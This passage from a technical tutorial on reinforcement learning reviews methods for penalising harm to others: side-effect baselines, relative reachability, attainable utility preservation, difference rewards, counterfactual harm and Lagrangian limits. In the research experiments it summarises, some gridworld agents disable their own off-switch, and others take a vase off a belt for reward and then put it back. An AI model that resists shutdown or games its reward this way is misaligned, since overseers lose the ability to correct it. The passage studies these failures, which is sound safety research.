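The robot may head straight for the goal because the target does not carry the person's gain from being freed back to the robot's earlier steps. Suppose that going straight to the goal is worth 8 to the robot and going by way of the vat is worth 6. Freedom is worth 10 to the person, captivity is worth 0, β is 0.5 and γ is 1. The person is still captive after a first step in either direction, so their half of the target is 0 in both cases. The step towards the goal scores 0.5 × 8 = 4 and the step towards the vat scores 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the robot heads for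 the goal. A target that carried the person's gain back along the route would give the detour 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.

The empathic network learns that smashing the vat is good once the robot is next to it. The values of earlier steps don't reflect this, because their targets bootstrap from the selfish network, which doesn't account for the person. Empathic DQN can therefore make a robot avoid causing harm or give help when either is one step away, but it provides no reason to set out on a rescue. Lowering β would not fix this, because it would only reduce the weight on the robot's own route without adding value to the route that leads to the vat.

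In the earlier results, injuring a cat and taking a battery both change the other agent's position immediately, which is the kind of effect that Empathic DQN can handle.

### Values that can only rise

The random-reward method has a weakness of its own in the way it learns the Qᵢ. Instead of moving each estimate part of the way towards a target, Tong and colleagues replace it only when the new number is higher:

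Qᵢ(s, a) ← max[ Qᵢ(s, a), Rᵢ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

This shortcut is sensible in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Every estimate starts at 0, and the random rewards are never negative, so no estimate starts above the true optimal value. If no estimate is too high, then the new number, Rᵢ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′), can't be too high either, because the same formula gives the true value when the true values replace the estimates. The estimates therefore rise towards the optimal values without exceeding them. A single better result raises an estimate at once, with no step size to tune. The vat rooms are deterministic, since the trapped person never moves and smashing a vat always breaks it.

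The argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that an action leads to a state worth 100 nine times out of ten and to a state worth 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting and the immediate reward, its true value is 90. The update sets the estimate to 100 after the first good outcome, and no number of bad outcomes will lower it. Ordinary Q-learning would lower the estimate after each bad outcome, so the estimate would hover around 90. Using a neural network instead of a table would make the problem worse, because the update would also lock in any estimate that was too high by accident.

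The same thing happens if the world changes. If someone builds a wall across a path that was once open, the path keeps its old value. Other agents make most environments both random and changeable, and the resulting errors are all optimistic. Once the agent has come through a gamble unharmed, it will rate the gamble as safe, both for itself and for anyone else it imagines in its place.

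## Deciding what counts as harm

To turn estimates of another agent's value into a cost for harming it, the designer has to choose a baseline, the situation with which to compare the outcome. Suppose a child is playing by a pond and a robot estimates her value at 10. She slips, through nobody's fault, and without help her value will fall to 2. The robot pulls her out wet and shaken, with a value of 9. She is worse off by 1 than before she slipped, but better off by 7 than she would have been without the robot.

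### Three baselines and three ways to count

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split penalties of this kind into two choices: a baseline state, and a measure of how far the current state departs from it. If the measure is another agent's value, V, the target becomes

y = r − λ f( V(s_base) − V(s′) ) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

The main candidates for s_base are:

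- the initial state, in which the learning agent started;
- inaction, the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start;
- stepwise inaction, the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing on the latest step only.

The function f determines how gains affect the target. A designer can penalise only losses with f(d) = max(0, d), penalise losses and reward gains with f(d) = d, or penalise any change with f(d) = |d|. The table shows what each combination adds to the target when λ = 1, first for rescuing the child and then for standing by.

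| Baseline | Child's value in it | Losses only | Gains rewarded | Any change penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 10 | −1 / −8 | −1 / −8 | −1 / −8 |
| Inaction | 2 | 0 / 0 | +7 / 0 | −7 / 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 2 | 0 / 0 | +7 / 0 | −7 / 0 |

With the initial state as the baseline, the rescue counts as a harm of 1, but the robot still has a reason to help because standing by counts as a harm of 8. With either inaction baseline, penalising only losses makes the robot indifferent between rescuing her and standing by, so a step cost of 1 is enough for it to leave her in the water. Rewarding gains gives the rescue a bonus of 7, and penalising any change gives it the same penalty as an injury of that size.

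When gains count, the rescue scores 7 higher than the other option under any baseline, because the baseline subtracts the same amount from both. The baseline therefore affects a single choice only if f treats gains and losses differently, but it always matters over several steps. After the rescue, the inaction baseline stays at 2, so the robot receives the 7 again on every later step, for a total of 70 with γ = 0.9. If only losses count, the robot could later push the child's value from 9 back down to 2 without penalty under this baseline. The stepwise baseline moves up to 9 after the rescue, so the robot receives the 7 once and is penalized for any later harm.

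Rewarding gains against the stepwise baseline gives the robot an incentive to leave the gate to the pond open. If the child slips again tomorrow, the robot gets another reward of 7 for pulling her out, and it loses nothing for letting her slip, because she would have slipped anyway. The plain difference V(s′) − V(s), described earlier, removes this incentive, because the robot loses 8 when she slips and regains at most 8 when it pulls her out.

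### Blocking, undoing and standing by

The initial-state baseline can lead an agent to block changes that others make. In Sushi, a gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues built in 2018, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal, and it can knock the dish off the belt on the way without taking extra steps. Agents with this baseline and either of two measures described below knocked the dish off, because they would be penalized if the customer ate it, which can't be undone. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

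Measuring the customer's own welfare would solve this case, since eating raises it. But suppose two customers, Ben and Carol, both want the last dish, and Ben's value falls from 10 to 7 when Carol takes it. A penalty that counts only losses relative to the initial state would then penalize the robot by 3 unless it stops Carol.

The inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo a benefit. In the Vase gridworld, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. Several versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the 50 and put it back on the belt. The child's case shows why. Suppose the robot earns 50 for the rescue and is penalized for any change from the inaction baseline. If it leaves her safe on the bank, it receives a penalty of 7 on every step and ends up with 50 − 70 = −20. If it pushes her back in on the next step, it is penalized only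 once and ends up with 50 − 7 = 43.

The third failure is that the agent is not penalised for failing to help, because a losses-only penalty measured against either inaction baseline is always zero when the agent does nothing. In the vat experiments of Tong and colleagues, agents with only this kind of penalty left people trapped. Some designers want this behaviour. *RLVP* (2026), for example, recommends penalising harmful acts but never omissions. It also warns against training on a penalty without a task reward, which reduced task success to zero in every run.

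Doing nothing may itself be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if its driver does nothing. Measured against that baseline, a driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it anyway. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

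The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole on the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction from both the actual state and the baseline state, then compare the results. Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that this doesn't always work. In their example, an agent has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

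They therefore went back to the inaction baseline and proposed a different way to stop the agent from undoing benefits, which was to reward it for the state it should bring about rather than for the act. If the robot receives a reward of 10 for every step the child is out of the water, a penalty of 7 per step no longer makes it worthwhile to push her back in.

### Relative reachability

The gridworld agents above had no access to anyone's welfare. Their penalties measured which states the learning agent could still reach. Let N be the number of steps that the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the best route. The reachability of y from x is

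R(x; y) = expected value of γᴺ

which is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states z:

penalty = (1 / number of states) × sum over z of max[ 0, R(s_base; z) − R(s′; z) ]

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so after breaking one vase the agent can break a hundred more without further penalty. With relative reachability, the penalty grows with each vase broken. In a room with three vases, each whole or broken, there are 8 states. With γ = 1, breaking the first vase puts 4 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25 and the third 0.125, so each vase adds half as much as the one before, even if all three belong to different people.

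In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in three environments called Sushi, Vase and Box. In Box, one route to the goal leaves a box permanently stuck in a corner. The table covers relative reachability and attainable utility, the measure described next.

| Baseline | Sushi: leaves the dish alone | Vase: keeps the vase safe | Box: avoids the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | No | Yes | Yes |
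| Inaction | Yes | Only in some losses-only versions | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agents stored their values in tables and used a perfect model to predict what would happen if they did nothing. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a gridworld.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a small set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The agent learns Q-values Qᵢ for each of them and compares its action with doing nothing, ∅:

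penalty(s, a) = sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

r_AUP = r − λ × penalty(s, a) / [ sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

The divisor removes the arbitrary scale of the random rewards. Five random reward functions were enough to keep the agent from jamming the box in the corner. But the agent never finishes if λ is above 1, because reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every Qᵢ to zero. The penalty then equals the divisor, and the agent receives 1 − λ, which is negative.

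Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve, to keep it from disabling its off-switch. If people are about to shut the agent down, disabling the switch lets it achieve more than doing nothing would, so a losses-only penalty wouldn't apply. The full method behaved well in all five gridworlds tested, while a losses-only version disabled the switch. A version with the inaction baseline put a rescued vase back on the belt, and one with the initial state as its baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person.

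The full method planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. A version that learned by ordinary Q-learning, without a model, failed the switch test, for a reason that also applies to deep Q-networks. Suppose an auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because a Q-value assumes the best possible action from the next step on, and the agent could still disable the switch then. The penalty is the difference, 1, even though doing nothing would actually have led to shutdown, which is worth 0.

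*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions.

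The off-switch argument is about the learning agent's own power. It doesn't apply to other people's welfare, because penalising every change in their welfare would penalise the agent for rescuing someone. A designer can penalise any change in the agent's own options and still reward gains to others.

### The future-task method

The bonus for future tasks that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, mentioned earlier, also depends on what the agent can still reach. A future task i, with probability F(i), consists of reaching one particular state, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps this takes from s. In a deterministic world, the bonus is

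bonus(s) = λ D(s) × (sum over i of F(i) γ^Nᵢ(s))

where D(s) is 1 when the episode ends and 1 − γ before that, the weights that prevent double counting. An agent with this bonus takes the customer's sushi, because some future task might need it. To prevent this, the method replaces γ^Nᵢ(s) with

min[ γ^Nᵢ(s), γ^Nᵢ(s_base) ]

where s_base is the inaction baseline. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and a task would take 5 steps after inaction, which is worth 0.59. If the agent's actions lengthen it to 8 steps, its value drops to 0.43. Shortening it to 3 steps brings no credit. For deterministic worlds, Krakovna and colleagues proved that no policy earns a larger bonus than doing nothing, so the bonus alone never gives the agent a reason to interfere.

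The table shows the average number of interferences per episode in Sushi and the average number of side effects per episode in the other environments. In this vase room, the vase stands on the shortest route to the goal. In the coin rooms, the agent collects coins and may jam boxes against walls on the way. "Exact" versions compute the bonus without approximation, and the others estimate it with a neural network.

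| Added term | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

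The exact method ran out of memory in the largest room. The network worked there, but across the four rooms, agents using it still caused between 12% and 35% as many side effects as an agent with no added term. The network's rows are the relevant ones for deep Q-learning.

### The agent's options and other people's

All three methods protect what the learning agent can do. This often protects others too, because they share its surroundings and a broken vase is useless to everyone. In one of the 2019 gridworlds, attainable utility preservation kept the agent from bumping into a pacing human. The agent had no estimate of his pain and avoided the collision because it would have removed him from the grid, which would have changed the auxiliary Q-values.

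As the kitchen experiments showed, the approximation fails where the robot's options differ from other people's. If a robot puts the only ladder in a locked shed and has the only key, it can still reach every state it could before, but other people can't. Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, so spilling someone's insulin is penalized no more than breaking an ornament. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that people's feedback could supply better weights.

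An agent can expand its own options by taking things from others. A penalty that counts only the agent's lost options would not penalise a robot for collecting every battery in the room. Attainable utility preservation penalises the robot if the batteries let it achieve more, so the method gives some protection against hoarding, although it has no term for the effect on people left without batteries.

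### The difference reward

A more direct approach compares other people's welfare with and without the agent's action. Let W be the total value of all the other agents:

D(s, a) = W(state after a) − W(state after the default action)

For the rescue, D is 9 − 2 = 7. D uses the stepwise inaction baseline and rewards gains. It goes back to Wolpert and Tumer's work on large teams, where W is the result for the whole team. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls it the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film. The second term of D doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises D raises W by the same amount.

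The subtraction also makes learning easier. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, 168 agents each decide when to visit a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't crowded. If every agent receives the group's total as its reward, the choices of the other 167 obscure the effect of its own. Subtracting the total the group would get without that agent gives a "difference reward" with much less of this noise. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* compared the rewards in a similar problem. Agents with the group reward eventually found the best arrangement, but agents with the difference reward found it far sooner. Selfish agents did badly and got worse over time.

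Wolpert and Tumer set the agent's part of the outcome to zero, together with everything the agent had affected, and left the rest as it was, rather than simulating the alternative. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* likens this to a world in which the agent had never existed, but calls it fictional because it ignores how that world would have developed. In the example of the child, this shortcut gives the wrong value for D. Deleting only the robot from the final scene leaves her on the bank with a value of 9, so D is 0. Deleting the child too, since the robot affected her, makes D equal to 9. The correct value is 7, which requires simulating her in the water.

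A proper simulation needs a default action, a model of how the world changes next, a model of how the other agents respond, and those agents' values in the resulting state. The responses matter most when agents act in turn. *COSAC* (2026) extends the difference reward to agents acting in turn by including what later agents would have done after each alternative action.

A deep Q-learning system can avoid an explicit model by training a network W(s, a) on others' outcomes and computing W(s, a) − W(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing. The replay memory must then contain enough steps on which the agent did nothing. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues took the outcomes of inaction from the agent's own experience and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never waited. The results were similar to those with an exact model, but most of their gridworlds had no moving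 parts, so the assumption was usually true.

### Harm that disappears in an average

A network's predictions of expected value can fail to reflect harm when outcomes depend on chance. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give an example with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it. Treatment 2 therefore harms 10% of patients, while treatment 1 harms none.

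Suppose that survival is worth 1. A losses-only penalty on expected values compares 0.8 with the untreated 0.5 and finds no loss for either treatment. To detect the harm, the designer has to take the loss in each individual case first and average afterwards:

harm(a) = expected value of max[ 0, U(outcome of default) − U(outcome of a) ]

Here U is the affected person's utility, and both outcomes belong to the same person under the same circumstances. Richens and colleagues define benefit the same way with the signs reversed, and prove that benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility. This difference is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2 and 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1. An agent that weighs benefit and harm equally is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, while one that subtracts a further λ × harm prefers treatment 1.

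The default need not be inaction. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging a drug and standard clinical practice for judging a doctor's decision. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought this kind of harm into Q-learning. They estimate the probability that an action gives a person a worse immediate outcome than a reference action, multiply it by a weight and subtract it from the reward. Fitted Q-iteration, which learns from a fixed set of records, then uses the ordinary target. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the probability of harm is

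Φ( (m₀ − m) / √(σ² + σ₀² − 2ρσσ₀) )

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the action, m₀ and σ₀ are those under the reference action, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The correlation ρ describes how closely one person's two outcomes go together. No data can reveal it, because nobody receives both treatments at the same moment. Suppose that the action has a mean of 6, the reference action has a mean of 5 and both standard deviations are 1. The estimated probability of harm is 24% with ρ = 0, 16% with ρ = 0.5, and zero with ρ = 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

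They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with four possible treatments. These are the results with ρ = 0:

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Q-learning without a harm term | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Weight on harm 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Weight on harm 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Weight on harm 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

A weight of 5 cut the harm rate by 70% and lowered the average outcome by 16%, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "comparable level" suggests. The harm formula depends on ρ, but the policy without a harm term has the same harm rate, 0.268, for every ρ the paper reports, so the evaluation may have used one fixed value. The method also compares outcomes only within a single step. A treatment that makes a patient feel worse this month but better for years afterwards would count as harm, and the later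 improvement would not reduce the penalty.

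## Setting the weight on others

Besides measuring harm, a designer must decide how much of its own reward the robot should give up to prevent it. The simplest choice is a fixed weight on the harm. The designer can instead limit the total harm and let an algorithm find the weight, or give other agents strict priority.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

With λ = 0.5, two units of harm to the neighbour count as much as one unit of the robot's reward. In the garden example, crossing is worth 7.1 − 5λ, and the robot still changes route when the penalty 5λ reaches 3.249, which happens at λ of about 0.65. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.6, or from 0.7 to 70, lowers the value of crossing but doesn't change the robot's behaviour. A designer who tries 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 might wrongly conclude that the weight has no effect.

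The selfishness weight β sets the same kind of rate. If the robot maximises β times its own reward minus (1 − β) times the cost, then λ = (1 − β) / β, and the robot changes route when β is about 0.61. Senadeera and colleagues recomputed β for every action, but most methods keep the rate fixed.

The switching weight also depends on factors unrelated to the neighbour, such as the discount factor γ. It is 0.65 with γ = 0.9 but 0.43 with γ = 0.99, because the longer route then loses less value to discounting. A robot with λ = 0.5 would therefore trample the flowers at γ = 0.9 but spare them at γ = 0.99.

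The robot never chooses some compromises, whatever the weight λ. Suppose a path along the edge of the garden takes 3 steps and harms the neighbour by 3 on the first step. This path is worth 5.39 − 3λ. Crossing the garden is better at any λ below 0.855, and going round is better at any λ above 0.513, so the robot never takes the edge path. If the edge path harmed her by only 1, the robot would take it at weights between about 0.43 and 1.54.

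### Rewards have no common scale

An exchange rate needs fixed units on both sides, and rewards have no fixed units. As in Craft-World, multiplying the neighbour's rewards by 10 would have the same effect as multiplying λ by 10, although the neighbour would behave exactly as before.

One remedy is to rescale each agent's values so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. This assumes that every agent has the same amount at stake overall. In the garden, with only the two routes to consider, the robot's values of 3.851 and 7.1 become 0 and 1, and the neighbour's 15 and 20 do too. The robot's gain from crossing then equals the neighbour's loss, whether her loss before rescaling was 5 or 500.

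The result also depends on which outcomes the designer includes. If the designer includes a flood that could lower the neighbour's value to −80, her range grows from 5 to 100. The trampled garden then counts as a loss of 0.05, a twentieth of the previous figure, even though the flood has nothing to do with the robot.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) rescales the cost automatically during training. At each update, the method compares how strongly the reward and the cost would change the network's parameters, and multiplies the cost's influence by the ratio. Multiplying all rewards in a simulated navigation task by 0.1 or 10 hardly changed learning.

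That is useful in their setting, where a separate limit determines how much harm the agent may do. With a fixed weight it would be a mistake, because a harm of 5 would influence the network as much as a harm of 500. A designer cannot calculate from the rewards alone how much the neighbour's garden matters compared with the robot's delivery, so somebody has to judge that.

### A limit instead of a weight

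A designer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to price it. The problem then becomes

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the agent's expected sum of rewards, J_C is the expected sum of costs to others, and d is the limit. The limit is in units of cost, so nobody has to compare the neighbour's losses with the robot's reward in advance. The standard way to solve this is to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d) while adjusting λ:

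λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. The weight λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation".

The value target is still r − λc + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′), because the term λd is the same for every action. But the replay memory has to store r and c separately, as *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) does, so that the target for an old transition always uses the current λ. If the memory stored only r − λc, it would mix penalties computed with different values of λ.

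*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tested the approach on six simulated robots that learned to move with an average motor torque of at most 25%. The cost is wear on the robot's own motors rather than harm to others, but the algorithm works the same way for both. Each cell gives the torque, then the reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed λ = 0.1 | Adjusted λ |
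|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% / 94.4 | 32.8% / 16.5 | 24% / 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% / 3,364.1 | 13.6% / 823.5 | 25.2% / 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5% / 2,610.7 | 15.7% / 865.9 | 26% / 1,138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% / 617.1 | 28.5% / 1,151.8 | 24.3% / 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% / 2,989.5 | 13.87% / −0.4 | 26.7% / 1,547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7% / 1,313.1 | 16.6% / 1,012.2 | 15.2% / 1,031.5 |

The same fixed weight eliminated HalfCheetah's reward and left Humanoid's torque almost unchanged. With the adjusted weight, three robots met the limit and the other three exceeded it by at most 1.7 percentage points. Walker2d met the limit without any penalty, but the adjusted weight reduced its reward by more than 80% and left it slightly over the limit.

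A limit also allows harm that the robot could easily avoid. If d is 5, λ stays at 0 and the robot crosses the garden every time, even if a harmless route would reduce its own reward by only 0.01. And because d applies to an average, a limit of 2.5 allows one delivery in a hundred to do 250 units of damage if the rest do none. A designer can keep a small fixed penalty alongside the limit to discourage easily avoidable harm, or set a separate limit on severe harms.

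### A limit that no greedy policy can use

Suppose the average cost per delivery must be at most 2.5. The best policy crosses the garden half the time. It has an expected cost of 2.5 and an expected reward of 0.5 × 7.1 + 0.5 × 3.851, or about 5.48. But a greedy Q-network always takes the action with the highest value, so it either crosses every time, at a cost of 5, or never crosses and earns only 3.851.

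With η = 0.1, each update after a crossing raises λ by 0.1 × (5 − 2.5) = 0.25, and each update after the longer route lowers it by 0.25. Starting from 0, λ rises to 0.25, 0.5 and then 0.75. The robot then takes the longer route, which lowers λ to 0.5, so it crosses again and λ returns to 0.75. This cycle repeats forever. The average cost over many deliveries is 2.5, but once training stops, the deployed robot will either always cross or never cross.

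Finding the exact weight wouldn't determine how often the agent should cross. At λ = 0.6498, crossing and going round both have a Q-value of 3.851, and any mixture of the two has the same expected value.

One remedy is to save the networks from both phases and pick one at random for each delivery. Another is to choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on their values:

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3.249 − 5λ) / τ))

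where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. If only the choice at the start is random and τ = 0.5, the same updates take λ to 0.25, 0.49, 0.66 and then 0.65, where it stays, and the robot crosses half the time. With τ = 0.1 the probability changes so abruptly near 0.65 that λ swings again unless η is smaller. A robot that remembered whether it crossed last time could also alternate without any randomness, but its memory would have to be part of the state.

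Most research on Lagrange multipliers avoids the problem by training a policy that outputs probabilities. Tessler and colleagues note that deep Q-networks don't learn such a policy. Their results and most of those below come from algorithms that train a policy network alongside the value estimates, so they are only indirect evidence about deep Q-learning.

### Damping the swings

A network needs time to adapt to a new λ, and this delay makes the swings larger. Suppose the robot's behaviour lags four updates behind λ. When λ reaches 0.75, the robot should go round, but it keeps crossing for four more updates and λ climbs to 1.75. On the way down, the robot keeps going round after λ falls below 0.65, and λ drops to 0. As a result, λ swings between 0 and 1.75 instead of between 0.5 and 0.75.

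Stooke and colleagues explain the swings in the language of control engineering. The ordinary update adds up all past excess cost, so λ stays high until enough good behaviour has cancelled the sum. They added two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − J_C,prev))

Here I is the running sum of past excess, J_C,prev is the cost at the previous update, and the three K's are constants the designer chooses. The first term responds to the current excess and vanishes when the cost returns to the limit. The last term raises λ when the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still below the limit. This is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, the kind used to keep an oven at its set temperature.

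In tests with simulated robots that had to reach goals and avoid hazards, the first term removed most of the oscillation in cost. Raising K_I alone also did so, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Because λ can change quickly, the method keeps separate critics for reward and cost. It also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ to keep a large λ from causing huge learning steps.

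However, no such update can solve the greedy robot's problem. Damping helps λ settle at the right value, but at that value the robot still needs a policy that crosses half the time.

### What researchers use now

The ordinary update and the PID version are still the usual baselines. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that penalty weights are hard to choose and don't guarantee that an agent meets a limit, and lists Lagrange multipliers as a common approach. *SGPC* (2026) describes a version for algorithms that learn from stored transitions, as deep Q-learning does. This version trains separate critics for reward and cost, then alternates between updating the policy and λ.

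Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two updates with the best fixed weight for each limit. To find that weight they trained agents at 25 values of λ between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks. These are results from two of the navigation tasks, with the reward first and then the cost:

| Task and limit | Best fixed λ | Ordinary update | PID update |
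|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| PointGoal, 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| PointCircle, 10 | 43.42 / 3.91 | 42.43 / 9.61 | 41.30 / 4.10 |
| PointCircle, 25 | 45.16 / 4.75 | 41.80 / 19.94 | 46.10 / 23.37 |

Neither update was consistently better. The PID version did best in PointCircle with a limit of 25, but in PointGoal with a limit of 10 its cost was nearly three times the limit. Spoor and colleagues used the same small constants for every task and set K_D to zero, so better tuning might have improved these results, although the need for tuning is a drawback.

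The table also shows that the amount of reward lost to a stricter safety limit varies by task. With the best fixed weights, lowering the limit d from 25 to 10 reduced the reward by three quarters in PointGoal and by 4% in PointCircle. A designer who picks d without knowing this may give up a large share of the reward or almost none.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, change the update in two ways. Their method estimates how much of the change in cost comes from noise and from the policy's own learning, and corrects λ for it. It also tightens the limit gradually. If the cost starts at 5 and is not yet changing, and the final limit is 2.5, the temporary limit after time t is

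2.5 + 2.5(1 + kt) exp(−kt)

where k sets the speed. This is 5 at the start, 4.34 at kt = 1 and 3.0 at kt = 3. Zhang and colleagues report up to 74% fewer safety violations, a best case rather than an average. The gradual limit suits a simulator, but if the robot trains in a real street, the neighbours bear the extra harm that it allows early on.

Other methods add a penalty on the square of the excess cost, (κ/2) max(0, J_C − d)². When the cost is over the limit, this penalty affects the policy in the same way as adding κ(J_C − d) to λ, so it resembles the first term of the PID update. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that the penalty made λ more stable. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the penalty with a network that gives each state its own λ. In the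 garden example, such a network could assign a high weight near the flowers and a low one on the road. But it might also generalise the high weight to the harmless stretch of road beside the garden. The paper identifies this kind of mistake as one cause of instability.

These methods still require the designer to choose settings that affect the outcome. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) found that one standard method was very sensitive to the starting value of λ, though the paper used a single random seed. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps λ at the largest tested value that keeps the agent's reward above 75% of what it earns with no penalty. The cap was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two others. Capping λ brings back a rate of exchange, because the agent may exceed the limit if respecting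 it would require a higher λ.

### Putting others first

Strict priority does without any rate of exchange. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes an agent with two sets of Q-values. Q_R estimates its future reward. Q_V estimates its future violations of norms, such as a speed limit, and each violation counts as −1. The agent chooses in two steps:

1. It finds the highest Q_V of any available action and discards every action with a lower one.
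2. Among the remaining actions, it takes the one with the highest Q_R.

In Alcaraz's example, a taxi can stop on the road to pick up a customer, which has a Q_R of 100 but breaks a parking rule. It can also drive to a nearby parking spot at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, with Q_R values of 40, 60 and 80 respectively, but 70 km/h is over the speed limit. The first step rules out the two actions that break rules, and the second picks 50 km/h because it has a higher Q_R than 30 km/h. If these steps used costs instead of violations, the robot would go round the garden no matter how much it would gain by crossing.

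Alcaraz's main argument against penalties is that if rewards have no upper bound, some reward will always be large enough to outweigh the penalty. This is true, but many tasks have bounded rewards. In the garden, a weight above (7.1 + 10) / 5 = 3.42 makes crossing worse than even waiting forever. A better reason to doubt penalties is that they have less effect when harm is unlikely. If a route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming the flowers, the weight must be 1,000 times larger to have the same effect.

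Strict priority applies however small the probability of harm, but that isn't clearly an advantage. The robot would take any detour, however long, to avoid a one-in-a-million risk to a flower bed. If every route carried such a risk, it would never set out, even to deliver insulin.

Alcaraz also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation. That would turn a reward of −1 into 0, so the agent would benefit from the violation, and two violations would count no more than one. Both points are correct, but they don't apply to a penalty that the designer subtracts.

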